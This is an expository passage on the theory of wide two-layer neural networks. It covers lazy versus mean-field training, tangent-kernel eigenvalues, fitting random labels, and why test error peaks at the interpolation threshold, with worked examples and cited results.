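Training converges to the minimum-norm interpolator. In the tangent model, b is the vector of weight changes from initialization, so training ends at the exact fit whose weights are closest to their starting values.

Mei and Montanari (2020) point out in *The generalization error of random features regression* that stopping early has an effect much like that of a ridge penalty. By time t, training has fitted a fraction 1 − exp(−κ_i t) of the labels' component along v_i, while ridge regression fits a fraction κ_i/(κ_i + λ). Both methods fit components with large eigenvalues almost completely and those with small eigenvalues very little. With t = 1/λ, early stopping fits nearly 100% of a component with eigenvalue 10λ and ridge fits 91%, while for an eigenvalue of λ/10 they fit 9.5% and 9.1%.

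A random-feature model that starts with a = 0 automatically predicts zero at first. A fully trained network usually does not. With k(x) again denoting the kernel values between x and the training inputs, the tangent model then ends at

f(x) = k(x)ᵀK_n⁻¹y + [ f₀(x) − k(x)ᵀK_n⁻¹f₀ ]

The part in square brackets is zero on the training inputs but generally not elsewhere, so the random starting function affects predictions on new inputs. Theorists often remove this effect by starting the hidden units in pairs, with the same w_j and opposite output weights. The outputs of each pair cancel at the start but may no longer cancel as the weights change during training.

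### How far each weight moves

The tangent model is accurate when the features change little while the predictions change enough to fit the labels. Chizat and colleagues call this lazy training. For squared loss, they show that it occurs when

(distance from starting predictions to labels) × (curvature) / (slope)² is much less than 1

where slope and curvature are the sizes of the first and second derivatives of the predictions with respect to the weights. Multiplying the model by α multiplies both derivatives by α, so the ratio falls as 1/α, provided that the starting predictions stay close to zero.

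A model with a single weight shows why. Let f(w) = α(w² − 1), with w starting at 1, where f is zero, and a label of 1 to fit. The ratio is 1/(2α). For α = 1, the linear approximation predicts that w must move by 0.5 to fit the label. The true value is 0.414, and the slope grows by 41% over that distance. For α = 100, the linear approximation predicts 0.005, the true value is 0.00499, and the slope grows by only 0.5%. When the output scale α is large, the weight needs to move only slightly to fit the label, so the model stays nearly linear.

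Width has a similar effect in a two-layer network with α = 1/√N. Take σ(z) = max(0, z), output weights of ±1, normally distributed w_j and one training input of length 1. The starting prediction is 0 and the label is 1. About N/2 units are active on this input, and the gradient for each has length 1/√N. If each active w_j moves a distance δ in the direction that helps, the prediction rises by

(N/2) × (1/√N) × δ = δ√N/2

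The fit therefore requires δ = 2/√N. The combined movement of all the units is √(N/2) × δ = √2 at any width, so each unit moves less in a wider network. Some units with output weight −1 switch off as their w_j·x falls below zero, and these are the units where the linear approximation fails. The table compares this scaling with α = 1/N, for which the same calculation gives δ = 2.

| Hidden units N | Movement per active unit, α = 1/√N | Share of all units that switch off, α = 1/√N | Estimated movement per active unit, α = 1/N |
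|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 4% | 2 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.4% | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 0.04% | 2 |

The first layer can contribute to the fit even when its weights move only slightly. Jacot and colleagues note that each hidden unit's activity changes less as the width grows, but the combined effect of these changes on the output remains substantial. In the calculation above, these changes account for the whole fit.

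The weights must move further to fit more examples. The squared length of the minimum-norm solution is yᵀK_n⁻¹y, which is at most proportional to n if the smallest eigenvalue of K_n stays above a positive constant. The average movement per unit is then at most of order √(n/N). A network wide enough to be lazy with 100 examples may not be lazy with 100,000.

### How wide the network must be

According to *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024), as the width grows with the training set fixed, the trained network converges to the predictor given by gradient flow with the tangent kernel, and its test error converges too. Jacot and colleagues had proved the main step for smooth activation functions by showing that the kernel converges to a fixed limit at initialization and stays there during training.

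It is harder to say what width is enough for a given n and d. Montanari and Zhong give a theorem for networks with output scale γ/√N, where γ is a positive number and γ = 1 is close to common practice. They assume a smooth activation function, inputs spread evenly over a sphere of radius √d, paired hidden units and a trained first layer with fixed output weights. The theorem has two main conditions, in which C is a constant:

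- Nd exceeds n by a factor that is a power of log(Nd)
- γ ≥ C √(n²/(Nd))

The training error then falls to zero exponentially fast. The theorem also bounds the difference between the trained network and the minimum-norm tangent interpolator on new inputs. This bound shrinks towards zero as γ grows, so a large output scale can put even a moderately wide network in the lazy regime.

At γ = 1, the second condition requires Nd to be at least of order n². For n = 10,000 and d = 784, that is about 128,000 hidden units, even if C is only 1. Having at least as many weights as examples, Nd ≥ n, requires only 13. Montanari and Zhong think the requirement is probably this large because of a weakness in the proof. Montanari (2025), in *Overparametrized models*, suggests that γ ≥ C√(n/(Nd)) is probably sufficient. The estimate of movement per unit supports this. For inputs of length √d, it becomes √(n/(Nd))/γ,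 which is small when γ is well above √(n/(Nd)).

### Mean-field scaling

With α = 1/N, the movement per unit does not shrink as the network widens. The estimate of 2 in the table is itself too low, because a movement of that size switches off many of the units that were supposed to help. The linear calculation has broken down, and more hidden units do not repair it. Chizat and colleagues bound the expected value of their laziness ratio by a constant times

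1/√N + 1/(Nα)

For α = 1/√N, both terms vanish as N grows, whereas for α = 1/N, the second term stays at 1. Theorists call the latter the mean-field scaling because its limit describes how the distribution of hidden units evolves, rather than each unit separately. Each gradient is smaller by a factor of √N than under the lazy scaling, so the step size must grow with N to keep the training speed fixed.

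The same choice can be made through the initial weights. *Dynamical phenomena in nonlinear learning* (Montanari, 2025) keeps the factor 1/N and varies the initial size of the output weights. If these weights start at order √N, their product with 1/N is of order 1/√N and training is lazy. If they start at order 1, the network is in the mean-field regime, and the w_j can turn towards directions that matter for the task.

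Training error is not enough to tell which regime a network is in. Chizat and colleagues trained a network with 20 hidden units on 15 points in the plane, starting once from small random weights and once from large ones. Training error came close to zero both times. The units that started with small weights turned towards the three directions that had generated the labels, but the units hardly moved when the initial weights were large.

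### Which networks the two models describe

A random-feature model is exact for a two-layer network with a frozen first layer, because the network's output is linear in its trained weights at every width and output scale. When both layers are trained, the model is only an analogy. Even if training is lazy, the full network's kernel contains a first-layer term that K_RF lacks. If training is not lazy, the features depend on the labels, and no kernel fixed in advance describes the result.

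The tangent model approximates a fully trained network only under lazy training. Theorists often study the random-feature model first because it is easier to analyse. Its N features are independent given the input, whereas the tangent model's features come in blocks of d that share one random vector.

A linear model can reproduce the shape of a network's test-error curve but put the peak at the wrong width. In the MNIST experiment by Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, the test error of the fully trained network peaked near 50 hidden units. A random-feature model has only one trainable weight per hidden unit for each output, so its threshold for the same 4,000 images would be at 4,000 hidden units. The tangent model has as many weights as the network, but this match is not evidence that training was lazy, because the number of weights doesn't depend on how far they move during training.

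## How a linearised network fits random labels

To fit n training labels exactly, a linearised network must solve n linear equations in its trained weights. Replacing true labels with random ones changes only the right-hand sides of these equations. The network's features alone therefore determine whether it can fit every possible list of labels.

### Rank and the number of weights

The model fits the n training labels y exactly if its weight vector b satisfies Φb = y, where the rows of Φ are the feature vectors of the training examples. (If the tangent model starts from a nonzero function f₀, y − f₀ replaces y.) The possible values of Φb are the linear combinations of the columns of Φ, so the model can fit every list of n labels if and only if Φ has rank n, meaning that n of its columns are linearly independent. If the rank is lower, the labels it can fit form a space of fewer than n dimensions,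 and labels drawn from a normal distribution lie outside that space with probability one.

Φ has rank n exactly when the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix K_n = ΦΦᵀ is positive. For any vector c of n numbers, cᵀK_n c = ‖Φᵀc‖², which is zero only when the rows of Φ, weighted by the entries of c, sum to zero. If Φ has rank n, this happens only for c = 0.

In the random-feature model, each hidden unit adds one column to Φ, so fitting arbitrary labels requires N ≥ n. In the tangent model with a trained first layer, each unit adds d columns, so the requirement is Nd ≥ n.

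Even with enough columns, too few may be independent. If σ(z) = z, every random feature w_j·x is a linear function of the input, so the rank never exceeds d, however many units the network has. Some inputs also make certain labels impossible to fit. With σ(z) = max(0, z) and no constant terms, doubling an input doubles the output, so no choice of weights gives the label 1 to both x and 2x.

For random features with a smooth activation function such as tanh, N = n random units almost surely suffice to fit any labels on n inputs, provided no two inputs are parallel. Under this condition, some choice of n first-layer vectors makes the n × n matrix Φ invertible. The determinant of Φ is therefore an analytic function of those vectors that is not zero everywhere, so it is zero only on a set of probability zero.

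### An exact fit with 2n + d weights

A designer who may choose the first layer to suit the data can fit any labels with very few weights. Zhang and colleagues give a construction with n hidden units and only 2n + d weights, which for the CIFAR-10 training set comes to 102,352. All the units share one direction u, and each has its own threshold t_j and output weight a_j:

f(x) = a₁ max(0, u·x − t₁) + … + a_n max(0, u·x − t_n)

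Projecting onto almost any direction u sends distinct inputs to distinct points z₁ < z₂ < … < z_n on a line. We choose thresholds so that t₁ < z₁ < t₂ < z₂ < … < t_n < z_n, which means only the first k units are active at z_k. The equations for the output weights are therefore triangular, and we can solve them in order, one weight at a time.

Suppose the inputs project to 1, 2 and 3, the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and the labels are 1, −1 and 1. The first equation is 0.5a₁ = 1, so a₁ = 2. The second is 1.5a₁ + 0.5a₂ = −1, so a₂ = −8, and the third gives a₃ = 16. The function fits all three labels exactly, but at 2.5, halfway between the last two points, it equals −4, far outside the range of the labels. This overshoot gets worse with many inputs, because some neighbouring points on the line will be very close together, and the function needs a steep slope between them if their labels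 differ.

The construction proves that suitable weights exist. Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018) point out in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* that it gives no reason to expect training to find them. Gradient descent starts from random first-layer vectors that point in many directions, and nothing in the procedure aligns them along a single direction. A linearised network avoids this difficulty because gradient descent reaches an exact fit whenever Φ has rank n.

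### How large the smallest eigenvalue is

Montanari and Zhong prove that the tangent model attains rank n at almost the smallest possible width. As before, the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere of radius √d and the random first-layer vectors have length 1. The theorem covers max(0, z) and other common activation functions, but excludes low-degree polynomials. It requires

Nd / (log Nd)^C ≥ n

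for some constant C. It also requires n to grow like a power of d that is not close to a whole number greater than 1. With probability approaching one as the sizes grow, the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix is then at least a positive constant, up to a vanishing error. The labels play no part in this condition, so the same random first layer works for every list of labels at once.

For n well below d², the constant is the variance of σ′(G), where G is a standard normal variable. If σ(z) = max(0, z), then σ′(G) is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its variance is 1/4.

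A short calculation shows where this number comes from. Rescale the inputs to length 1 and let t be the inner product of two of them. In the limit of infinite width, the first-layer part of the tangent kernel is

t (π − arccos t) / 2π = t/4 + t²/2π + … for small t

Two independent random inputs in high dimension are nearly perpendicular, with t around 1/√d, so the term t/4 dominates off the diagonal. On the diagonal t = 1, and the kernel value is 1/2 rather than 1/4. This gives

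K_n ≈ ¼ (table of inner products) + ¼ (identity matrix)

The matrix of inner products has at most d positive eigenvalues, and the rest are zero. When n exceeds d, the remaining eigenvalues of K_n are therefore close to 1/4. One part of the neglected t² terms cannot lower these eigenvalues, and the rest shifts them by at most order √n/d, so the approximation needs n well below d². When n is between d² and d³, the t² terms also matter, and the constant in the theorem drops to 1/4 − 1/(2π), or about 0.09.

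The identity matrix comes from a part of each training example's feature vector, of squared length about 1/4, that is nearly perpendicular to the features of all the other examples. The model can fit pure noise by using this part to adjust its prediction for one example while barely changing the others. The identity matrix also acts like a ridge penalty when the model predicts new labels. Training the output weights as well adds the kernel K_RF, which has no negative eigenvalues and so cannot lower the smallest eigenvalue of the total kernel.

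Montanari and Zhong show that the finite-width network's kernel matrix matches its infinite-width limit up to a relative error of about √(n/Nd), times a power of a logarithm. Ignoring the logarithm, every eigenvalue is within about 10% of its limiting value when the network has 100 weights per example.

An actual two-layer network can also approximate the tangent model. The derivative σ′(w·x)(u·x) is approximately the difference between σ((w + εu)·x) and σ((w − εu)·x), divided by 2ε. A network with 2N hidden units can therefore approximate a tangent model with N hidden units as closely as desired, but its output weights are of order 1/ε.

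### The transition at one weight per example

The power of log(Nd) in the theorem seems to come from the proof, not the model. Montanari and Zhong tested this with d = 20 and σ(z) = max(0, z). They varied n and Nd, ran each setting ten times, and recorded the training error and how often the kernel matrix was singular (had no inverse). The matrix's smallest eigenvalue became positive and the training error vanished, both abruptly, as Nd/n passed 1. With 444 examples, that happens at about 23 hidden units, whereas a random-feature model needs 444.

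In *Eigenvalue distribution of the Neural Tangent Kernel in the quadratic scaling*, Benigni and Paquette (2025) derive the exact limiting distribution of the eigenvalues near this threshold, when n grows in proportion to Nd and N in proportion to d. Their proof replaces the nonlinear part of σ′ with independent random noise, which does not change the limit.

In the simplest case, σ′ has no linear component and the output weights are ±1. Almost all the eigenvalues, divided by a constant that depends on σ, then lie between (1 − √γ)² and (1 + √γ)², where γ = n/(Nd). The table gives these limits.

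| Weights per example, Nd/n | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 2.91 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 1.73 |
| 100 | 0.81 | 1.21 |

The lower limit is zero at exactly one weight per example. A model just past the threshold can fit any labels, but some lists of labels require very large weights. Going from one weight per example to two raises the lower limit above zero, and after that the gains become smaller.

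These calculations assume evenly spread inputs, but real images include near-duplicates. For two inputs of length 1 separated by a small angle θ, in radians, the smaller eigenvalue of their 2 × 2 first-layer kernel matrix is about θ/(2π), so an angle of 0.01 gives about 0.0016, far below 1/4. *Bounds for the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK for arbitrary spherical data* (2024) bounds the smallest eigenvalue for any inputs on a sphere in terms of the smallest separation between them. For evenly spread inputs, this eigenvalue stays near a constant, up to logarithmic factors, once d is of order log n, so high dimension helps mainly by keeping random inputs apart.

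Bombari, Amani and Mondelli (2022), in *Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization*, extend the eigenvalue result to deep networks with smooth activation functions and to a broader class of input distributions. The number of weights between the last two hidden layers must exceed n by logarithmic factors, so layers can have as few as about √n units. In practice, networks fit random CIFAR-10 labels with roughly 20 weights per image, but the theorem does not cover this case because it requires the number of weights to grow faster than n(log n)⁸. For n = 50,000, the factor (log n)⁸ is about 190 million, so a bound stated "up to logarithmic factors" can be a poor guide to the width of a particular network, even though it describes how the requirement grows.

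### Why a limit on the weights is necessary

A linear model with fewer than n weights cannot fit arbitrary labels on n examples, because there are more equations than unknowns. The same count does not rule out a fit by a nonlinear network. Montanari and Zhong point out that with a sawtooth activation function, a fixed number of hidden units can fit any number of examples to any chosen accuracy. Increasing a weight puts more teeth between neighbouring inputs, until some setting gives every input the right value to within that accuracy. The fit then depends on the weight's value to many decimal places.

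They therefore prove an upper limit for networks whose weights have bounded size. Let each first-layer vector have length at most L, and let the output weights have root-mean-square size at most L. Assign random labels of +1 or −1 to normally distributed inputs. If the network gives noticeably more than half of the examples an output of the correct sign and of size at least δ, then

n ≤ constant × Nd log(Ld/δ)

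We can understand this by counting bits. A list of n random binary labels contains n bits. A weight of size at most L, specified only as precisely as a margin of δ requires, can hold about log(Ld/δ) bits, so Nd such weights cannot store many more than Nd log(Ld/δ) labels. When L and 1/δ grow no faster than a power of d, this limit is of order Nd log d. The tangent model can already fit that many labels, up to logarithmic factors, so moving the first-layer vectors far from their starting values adds little capacity as long as the weights stay moderate in size.

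Deep networks can fit n examples with fewer than n weights if the weights can have many bits of precision. *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (2026) studies networks of width W and depth L, which have about W²L weights. When the inputs are not too close together, W²L² only needs to be about n, up to logarithmic factors, so roughly n/L weights are enough. When some inputs are exponentially close, the network needs on the order of n weights.

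The number of random labels a network can fit also depends on what counts as a fit. Regression requires f(x_i) = y_i, while classification only requires f(x_i) to have the same sign as y_i. Montanari and Zhong cite Thomas Cover's 1965 result that a single unit with d weights can classify up to about 2d examples with random labels, twice as many as it could fit exactly.

### Gradient descent on the network itself

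The rank argument shows that a linearised network can fit random labels. Du and colleagues proved that gradient descent also reaches zero training error on the original network, whose features change during training, if the network is wide enough. They used σ(z) = max(0, z), an output scale of 1/√N, normally distributed initial first-layer vectors and inputs of length 1. They trained the first layer and kept the output weights fixed at +1 or −1. Their result holds for any labels of bounded size.

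Let κ₀ be the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width kernel matrix. Du and colleagues show that κ₀ is positive whenever no two inputs are parallel. Under gradient flow, the squared residual after time t is then at most exp(−κ₀t) times its initial value, provided that

N ≥ constant × n⁶ / (κ₀⁴ q³)

where q is the permitted probability of failure. Gradient descent with a step size of order κ₀/n² has a similar guarantee, and so does training both layers, at the cost of a logarithmic factor in the width.

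The proof has to avoid circular reasoning, because the residual shrinks only while the kernel stays invertible, and the kernel stays invertible only while the weights remain close to their starting values.

1. At a large enough width, the kernel matrix at the start of training has a smallest eigenvalue of at least ¾κ₀.
2. If no w_j moves further than a distance R of order qκ₀/n², few hidden units switch on or off for any training input, and the smallest eigenvalue stays above ½κ₀.
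3. While it does, the residual decays exponentially. The gradients decay with it, so the total distance that any w_j travels is at most of order n/(κ₀√(qN)).
4. For a large enough N, this distance is smaller than R, so the weights can never leave the region in which step 2 applies.

To keep the distance in step 3 below R, the proof requires a width that grows as n⁶. For n = 1,000, n⁶ is 10¹⁸, far larger than any width used in practice, and the dependence on κ₀, which is at most 1/2, multiplies the width by at least another 16. Du and colleagues used only simple probability bounds and expected that better ones would reduce the width. According to Montanari and Zhong, later proofs brought the condition down to Nd of order n², which gives a width of order 1,000 when n = d = 1,000.

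Experiments at realistic widths agree with the mechanism. Du and colleagues drew 1,000 inputs uniformly from a sphere in 1,000 dimensions and gave them normally distributed labels unrelated to the inputs. In wider networks, the training error fell faster, fewer units switched on or off, and the largest distance any w_j moved was smaller. *A Comparative Analysis of the Optimization and Generalization Property* (2019) reports a similar test with 50 inputs in 50 dimensions, random labels and 10,000 hidden units. Training error fell exponentially for all six initial sizes of the output weights tested.

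### Why random labels cost more to fit

A kernel matrix with positive eigenvalues lets the model fit any labels, but some labels take longer and need larger weights. Recall that the residual along eigenvector i of K_n decays like exp(−κ_i t). If y_i is the component of y along that eigenvector, the squared length of the minimum-norm interpolator is

yᵀK_n⁻¹y = Σᵢ y_i² / κ_i

A small eigenvalue therefore makes a component both slow to fit and expensive in weight.

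For example, two similar training inputs might each have kernel value 5.05 with itself and 4.95 with the other. The kernel matrix then has eigenvalue 10 for labels along (1, 1) and 0.1 for labels along (1, −1). The table compares four label vectors of length 1 for a model that starts at zero. Time is how long gradient flow takes to reduce the residual to 1% of its initial size.

| Share of the squared label length along (1, 1) | Fitting time | Length of the weight vector |
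|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| 99% | 23 | 0.45 |
| 50% | 43 | 2.25 |
| 0% | 46 | 3.16 |

Labels along (1, −1) take 100 times as long to fit as labels along (1, 1) and need weights 10 times as large. In the second row, the component along (1, −1) makes up only 1% of the squared label length but accounts for half of the squared weight length and nearly all of the fitting time. Labels that follow a smooth pattern are mostly the same for similar inputs, so they resemble the first row. Coin-flip labels have, on average, half of their squared length along each eigenvector, as in the third row.

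Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, prove that a sufficiently wide network with small initial weights follows these formulas closely. They then measured the components on real images, using two classes from MNIST and two from CIFAR-10, with 10,000 training images from each data set, labels of +1 and −1, and a network with 10,000 hidden units. The eigenvalues of the kernel matrix fell quickly. The true labels lay mostly along the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, whereas random labels had nearly equal components along all of them. Training was fastest for the true labels, slower for random labels, and slowest for labels chosen to lie along the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue.

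Random labels slow training more when the kernel's eigenvalues fall faster, which happens when the kernel separates nearby inputs poorly. For two inputs a small distance r apart, the smaller eigenvalue is about r²/2σ² for the Gaussian kernel and r/σ for the Laplacian, where σ is the kernel's width, so the Gaussian eigenvalue is much smaller at short distances. This agrees with the MNIST results of Belkin, Ma and Mandal, in which random labels slowed training far more with the Gaussian kernel than with the Laplacian. The tangent kernel of max(0, z) behaves like the Laplacian, since its smaller eigenvalue is proportional to the angle between the inputs. That may help explain why Zhang and colleagues found that random labels increased training time by only a small constant factor, although most of their networks were deep and all of them were classifiers, which only need the correct label's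 output to be the largest.

### A test-error bound that depends on the labels

Arora and colleagues also use the length of the weight vector to bound the test error. They consider any loss between 0 and 1 that is zero for a correct prediction and changes no faster than the prediction does. With high probability, a sufficiently wide network trained to zero error has an expected loss on new examples of at most

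√(2 yᵀK_n⁻¹y / n) + a small term of order √(log n / n)

where K_n is the infinite-width kernel matrix of the first layer. For labels of ±1, the bound also covers the share of new examples that the network misclassifies.

The argument uses Rademacher complexity. The weights move a total distance of about B = √(yᵀK_n⁻¹y) during training. Networks whose weights lie within B of their starting values form a much smaller class than all networks of that width, and the complexity of this class is at most about B/√(2n). Doubling this gives the bound. The class depends on the labels through B, so its complexity can differ between true and random labels. Zhang and colleagues' experiments are evidence against measures that depend only on the architecture and the inputs, so that objection does not apply here.

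The bound does not depend on N and can be calculated from the data before training. When Arora and colleagues replaced a growing share of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 labels with random ones, the bound and the test error rose together. For some simple targets, B stays bounded as n grows, so the bound shrinks like 1/√n. For example, if y = β·x for a fixed vector β, then B is at most 3‖β‖.

The required width can depend on the labels in a similar way. *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2019) shows that a width growing only like a power of log n is enough for a small test error in classification when the infinite-width kernel separates the two classes with a margin. The requirement Nd ≥ n still holds for a model that must fit every possible list of labels. Labels with a large margin are easier to fit, and the margin can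 distinguish true labels from random ones.

The bound is numerically loose. For a linear target on evenly spread inputs of length 1, β must have length √d for the labels to have a typical size of 1, and the bound becomes √(18d/n). With d = 784, it falls below 1 only when n exceeds about 14,000, although ordinary linear regression would recover β exactly from 784 noiseless examples. For random labels of ±1, yᵀK_n⁻¹y is on average the sum of 1/κ_i. The eigenvalues average 1/2, so this sum is at least 2n and the bound is typically 2 or more. A large bound is appropriate here because no network could predict labels that are pure noise.

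The bound is less satisfactory when the labels contain a pattern and a little noise. Montanari and Zhong note that in their setting it does not shrink as n grows, which follows from their eigenvalue theorem. When n is well above d and well below d², most eigenvalues are near 1/4, so label noise of variance τ² adds about 4τ²n to yᵀK_n⁻¹y, and the bound is at least about √8 τ. Flipping 1% of the labels gives τ² = 0.04 and a bound of about 0.56, which is above the 0.5 error rate of a coin flip. In practice, kernel machines tolerate far more noise than that. The bound also has the same value at every width, so it cannot explain why test error rises and falls as the network grows.

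## Why test error peaks at the interpolation threshold

A model at the interpolation threshold has just enough trained weights to fit its training labels, and those weights usually have to be very large. On new inputs, they magnify any noise in the training labels. The effect is simplest in linear regression with independent features, where the expected test error has an exact formula at every model size.

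### The peak in linear regression

Suppose the p features are independent standard normal variables and the labels are y = Φb* + noise, where the noise has variance τ². The excess test error is then ‖b̂ − b*‖², because an error of a given size in the weights increases the test error by the same amount in every direction.

When p is less than n, the least-squares weights differ from b* by (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀ(noise). When p exceeds n, the noise adds Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹(noise) to the minimum-norm interpolator. The expected squared length of either vector is

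variance = τ² (1/s₁² + 1/s₂² + …)

where s₁, s₂, … are the nonzero singular values of Φ, whose squares are the nonzero eigenvalues of the kernel matrix ΦΦᵀ. A small singular value means that some combination of the features hardly varies across the training inputs. To fit noise with that combination, the model has to give it a large weight. On new inputs the combination varies as much as any other, so the large weight causes large errors.

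Geometry gives the average of this sum over random features. Take p greater than n. The sum equals the trace of (ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹, and the ith diagonal entry of that matrix is 1/h_i², where h_i is the distance from the ith training feature vector to the space spanned by the other n − 1. The squared distance is a sum of p − n + 1 squared standard normal numbers, and the reciprocal of such a sum averages 1/(p − n − 1). There are n diagonal entries. For p less than n, the same argument applies to the columns of Φ instead of its rows. The results are

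variance = τ² p/(n − p − 1) for p ≤ n − 2

variance = τ² n/(p − n − 1) for p ≥ n + 2

The average is infinite for the three sizes in between because h_i is too often close to zero. *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) proves these formulas for any finite n and p. The table evaluates them for n = 100, τ² = 1 and ‖b*‖² = 5. The singular values come from the large-size approximation (√p − √n)².

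| Features p | Smallest squared singular value | Variance | Squared bias | Excess test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8.6 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 0.26 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 110 | 0.24 | 11 | 0.45 | 12 |
| 200 | 17 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 470 | 0.11 | 4.5 | 4.6 |

The variance is nearly the same with 50 features as with 200. Far above the threshold, it almost disappears because the model can fit the noise using many features, each with a small weight.

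### Why this model does not favour large sizes

The squared bias in the table rises with p. The minimum-norm interpolator recovers only the part of b* that lies in the space spanned by the n training feature vectors. A random n-dimensional space contains, on average, a fraction n/p of the squared length of b*. The squared bias is therefore

‖b*‖² (1 − n/p)

As p grows, the excess error approaches ‖b*‖², the excess error of a model that always predicts zero. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) shows that the best p in this model is always below the threshold. If ‖b*‖² exceeds τ², the error also has a shallow minimum above the threshold. For the values in the table, this minimum is 3.5, at about p = 180. The model therefore explains the peak and the start of the second descent, but not why the largest networks often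 predict best.

The comparison between sizes is also slightly artificial, because adding a feature here changes the target as well as the model. Belkin, Hsu and Xu keep the target fixed. In their example, it depends on 100 features, with ‖b*‖² = 1 and noise variance 0.04, and the model fits 40 examples using p of these features, chosen at random. The omitted features act as extra noise, which shrinks as p grows. The expected test error, including the noise in new labels, is 1.04 with no features, infinite near p = 40, and lowest, at 0.67, with all 100.

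The advantage of more features depends on choosing them without knowing which ones matter. If the squared coefficients fall like 1/j² and the model adds the most important features first, the same formulas give an error of about 0.12 with 14 features, compared with 0.67 with all 100.

Omitted features can produce a peak without any label noise. *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models* (Xu, Shen and Zhao, 2026) derives the limiting error when the features are randomly chosen frequencies of a Fourier series. This error is infinite at p = n even when the labels are noiseless. When the sample covers 40% of the possible observations and there is no noise, the error in the coefficients is 0.6 with every frequency included and at least 1 below the threshold. With enough noise, the smaller models have lower error.

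### The theorem for random features

In a random-feature model, the network size N can grow while the inputs and the target stay the same. Mei and Montanari calculated the model's test error exactly in the proportional regime, where N, n and d grow together at fixed ratios. In their setup, the inputs are drawn uniformly from a sphere of radius √d, the first-layer weights are random unit vectors, and ridge regression with penalty λ fits the output weights.

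The activation function matters only through a few numbers. For a random input, w_j·x is close to a standard normal variable G, and σ(G) splits into a constant, a multiple of G and a remainder uncorrelated with both:

σ(G) = μ₀ + μ₁G + remainder of variance μ*²

For σ(z) = max(0, z), these numbers are μ₀ = 0.40, μ₁ = 0.5 and μ*² = 0.091, so the linear part accounts for 73% of a feature's variance. Mei and Montanari show that replacing the remainder with independent Gaussian noise does not change the limiting test error. With this replacement, each hidden unit is a noisy measurement of a linear function of the input.

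The target splits in a similar way. Apart from a constant, it consists of a linear function β·x with ‖β‖² = F₁² and a nonlinear part of variance F*², which the theorem takes to be a random function with no preferred direction. The labels also contain noise of variance τ². The excess test error then approaches

F₁² B + (τ² + F*²) V + F*²

The factors B and V depend on N/d, n/d, the ratio μ₁/μ* and λ/μ*², but not on the target.

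- F₁²B is the error in learning the linear part of the target from noiseless labels.
- (τ² + F*²)V is the error from fitting noise. The nonlinear part of the target appears beside τ² because, at these sample sizes, the model cannot tell it from noise.
- The last F*² is the nonlinear part itself, which the model fails to predict at any width in this regime.

Mei and Montanari checked the second point with three targets. The first was x₁ plus label noise of variance 0.5. The other two replaced the noise with a nonlinear term of the same variance, either (x₁² − 1)/2 or x₁x₂/√2. The test errors were nearly the same, as the formula predicts when test error includes the noise in the test labels.

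Both B and V become infinite at N = n as λ goes to zero, and both decrease steadily as N grows beyond n. The table gives the formulas' values in the limit λ → 0 for the activation max(0, z) and n/d = 3.

| Hidden units per example, N/n | B | V |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.6 | 9.0 |
| 1.1 | 1.5 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 0.044 | 0.43 |

For a linear target with F₁² = 1 and no label noise, the test error equals the bias B. As N grows, B falls, peaks and falls again, and at N = 10n it is far below its lowest value before the threshold. In the linear regression model above, by contrast, the bias rose past the threshold.

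The peak without noise has the same cause as the peak from omitted features. No weighted sum of the N random features equals β·x exactly, because every feature contains a nonlinear remainder. The part of the target that the best weights miss acts like label noise. Below the threshold, B equals the error of those best weights multiplied by n/(n − N). At N = 0.9n, the best weights have an error of 0.16, but estimating them from n examples makes the error ten times as large.

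Mei and Montanari compared the theory with simulations for this noiseless target, again with n/d = 3. They used λ = 10⁻⁸ in place of zero, for numerical stability, and then λ = 10⁻³. Averages over 20 runs agreed closely with the predicted curves at several values of d. The penalty makes a large difference at the threshold itself, where the formula gives an error of about 150 for λ = 10⁻⁸ and 0.58 for λ = 10⁻³. (In their scaling, the penalty is λN/d times the squared length of the output weights, added to the mean squared training error.)

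The theorem fixes a positive λ, lets the sizes grow, and only then takes λ to zero. Mei and Montanari expect the minimum-norm interpolator, which has λ = 0 from the start, to have the same limiting error, but they did not prove it.

The proof also assumes evenly spread inputs, but the peak does not seem to depend on them. *A random matrix analysis of random Fourier features* (Liao, Couillet and Mahoney, 2020) proves that the peak occurs for sine and cosine features with almost no assumptions about the data, and its formulas match errors measured on real data sets, including MNIST. The peak there is at N = n/2 because each random vector supplies a sine and a cosine, each with its own trained weight. Strong correlations between features can also move the peak. *Shaping double descent in quantum extreme learning through model design* (Meyer, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2026) shows that the peak stays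 at one weight per example if a certain measure of correlation grows more slowly than the number of features.

### Which source of randomness causes the peak

A random-feature model has three sources of randomness: the first layer, the training inputs and the label noise. Mei and Montanari average only over the label noise, so their bias includes all the variation due to the other two. d'Ascoli, Refinetti and colleagues (2020), in *Double Trouble in Double Descent*, separate the three contributions for a linear target. They average over the label noise, then the first layer, then the training inputs, and attribute to each source the variance removed by averaging over it.

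When λ is close to zero, the contributions attributed to label noise and the first layer both diverge at N = n and then fall. The contribution of the training inputs and the remaining bias stay finite, and both are constant above the threshold. On this account, extra width helps an interpolating model only by reducing the variance due to label noise and the random first layer. The derivation uses the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, but its predictions matched simulations with d = 200.

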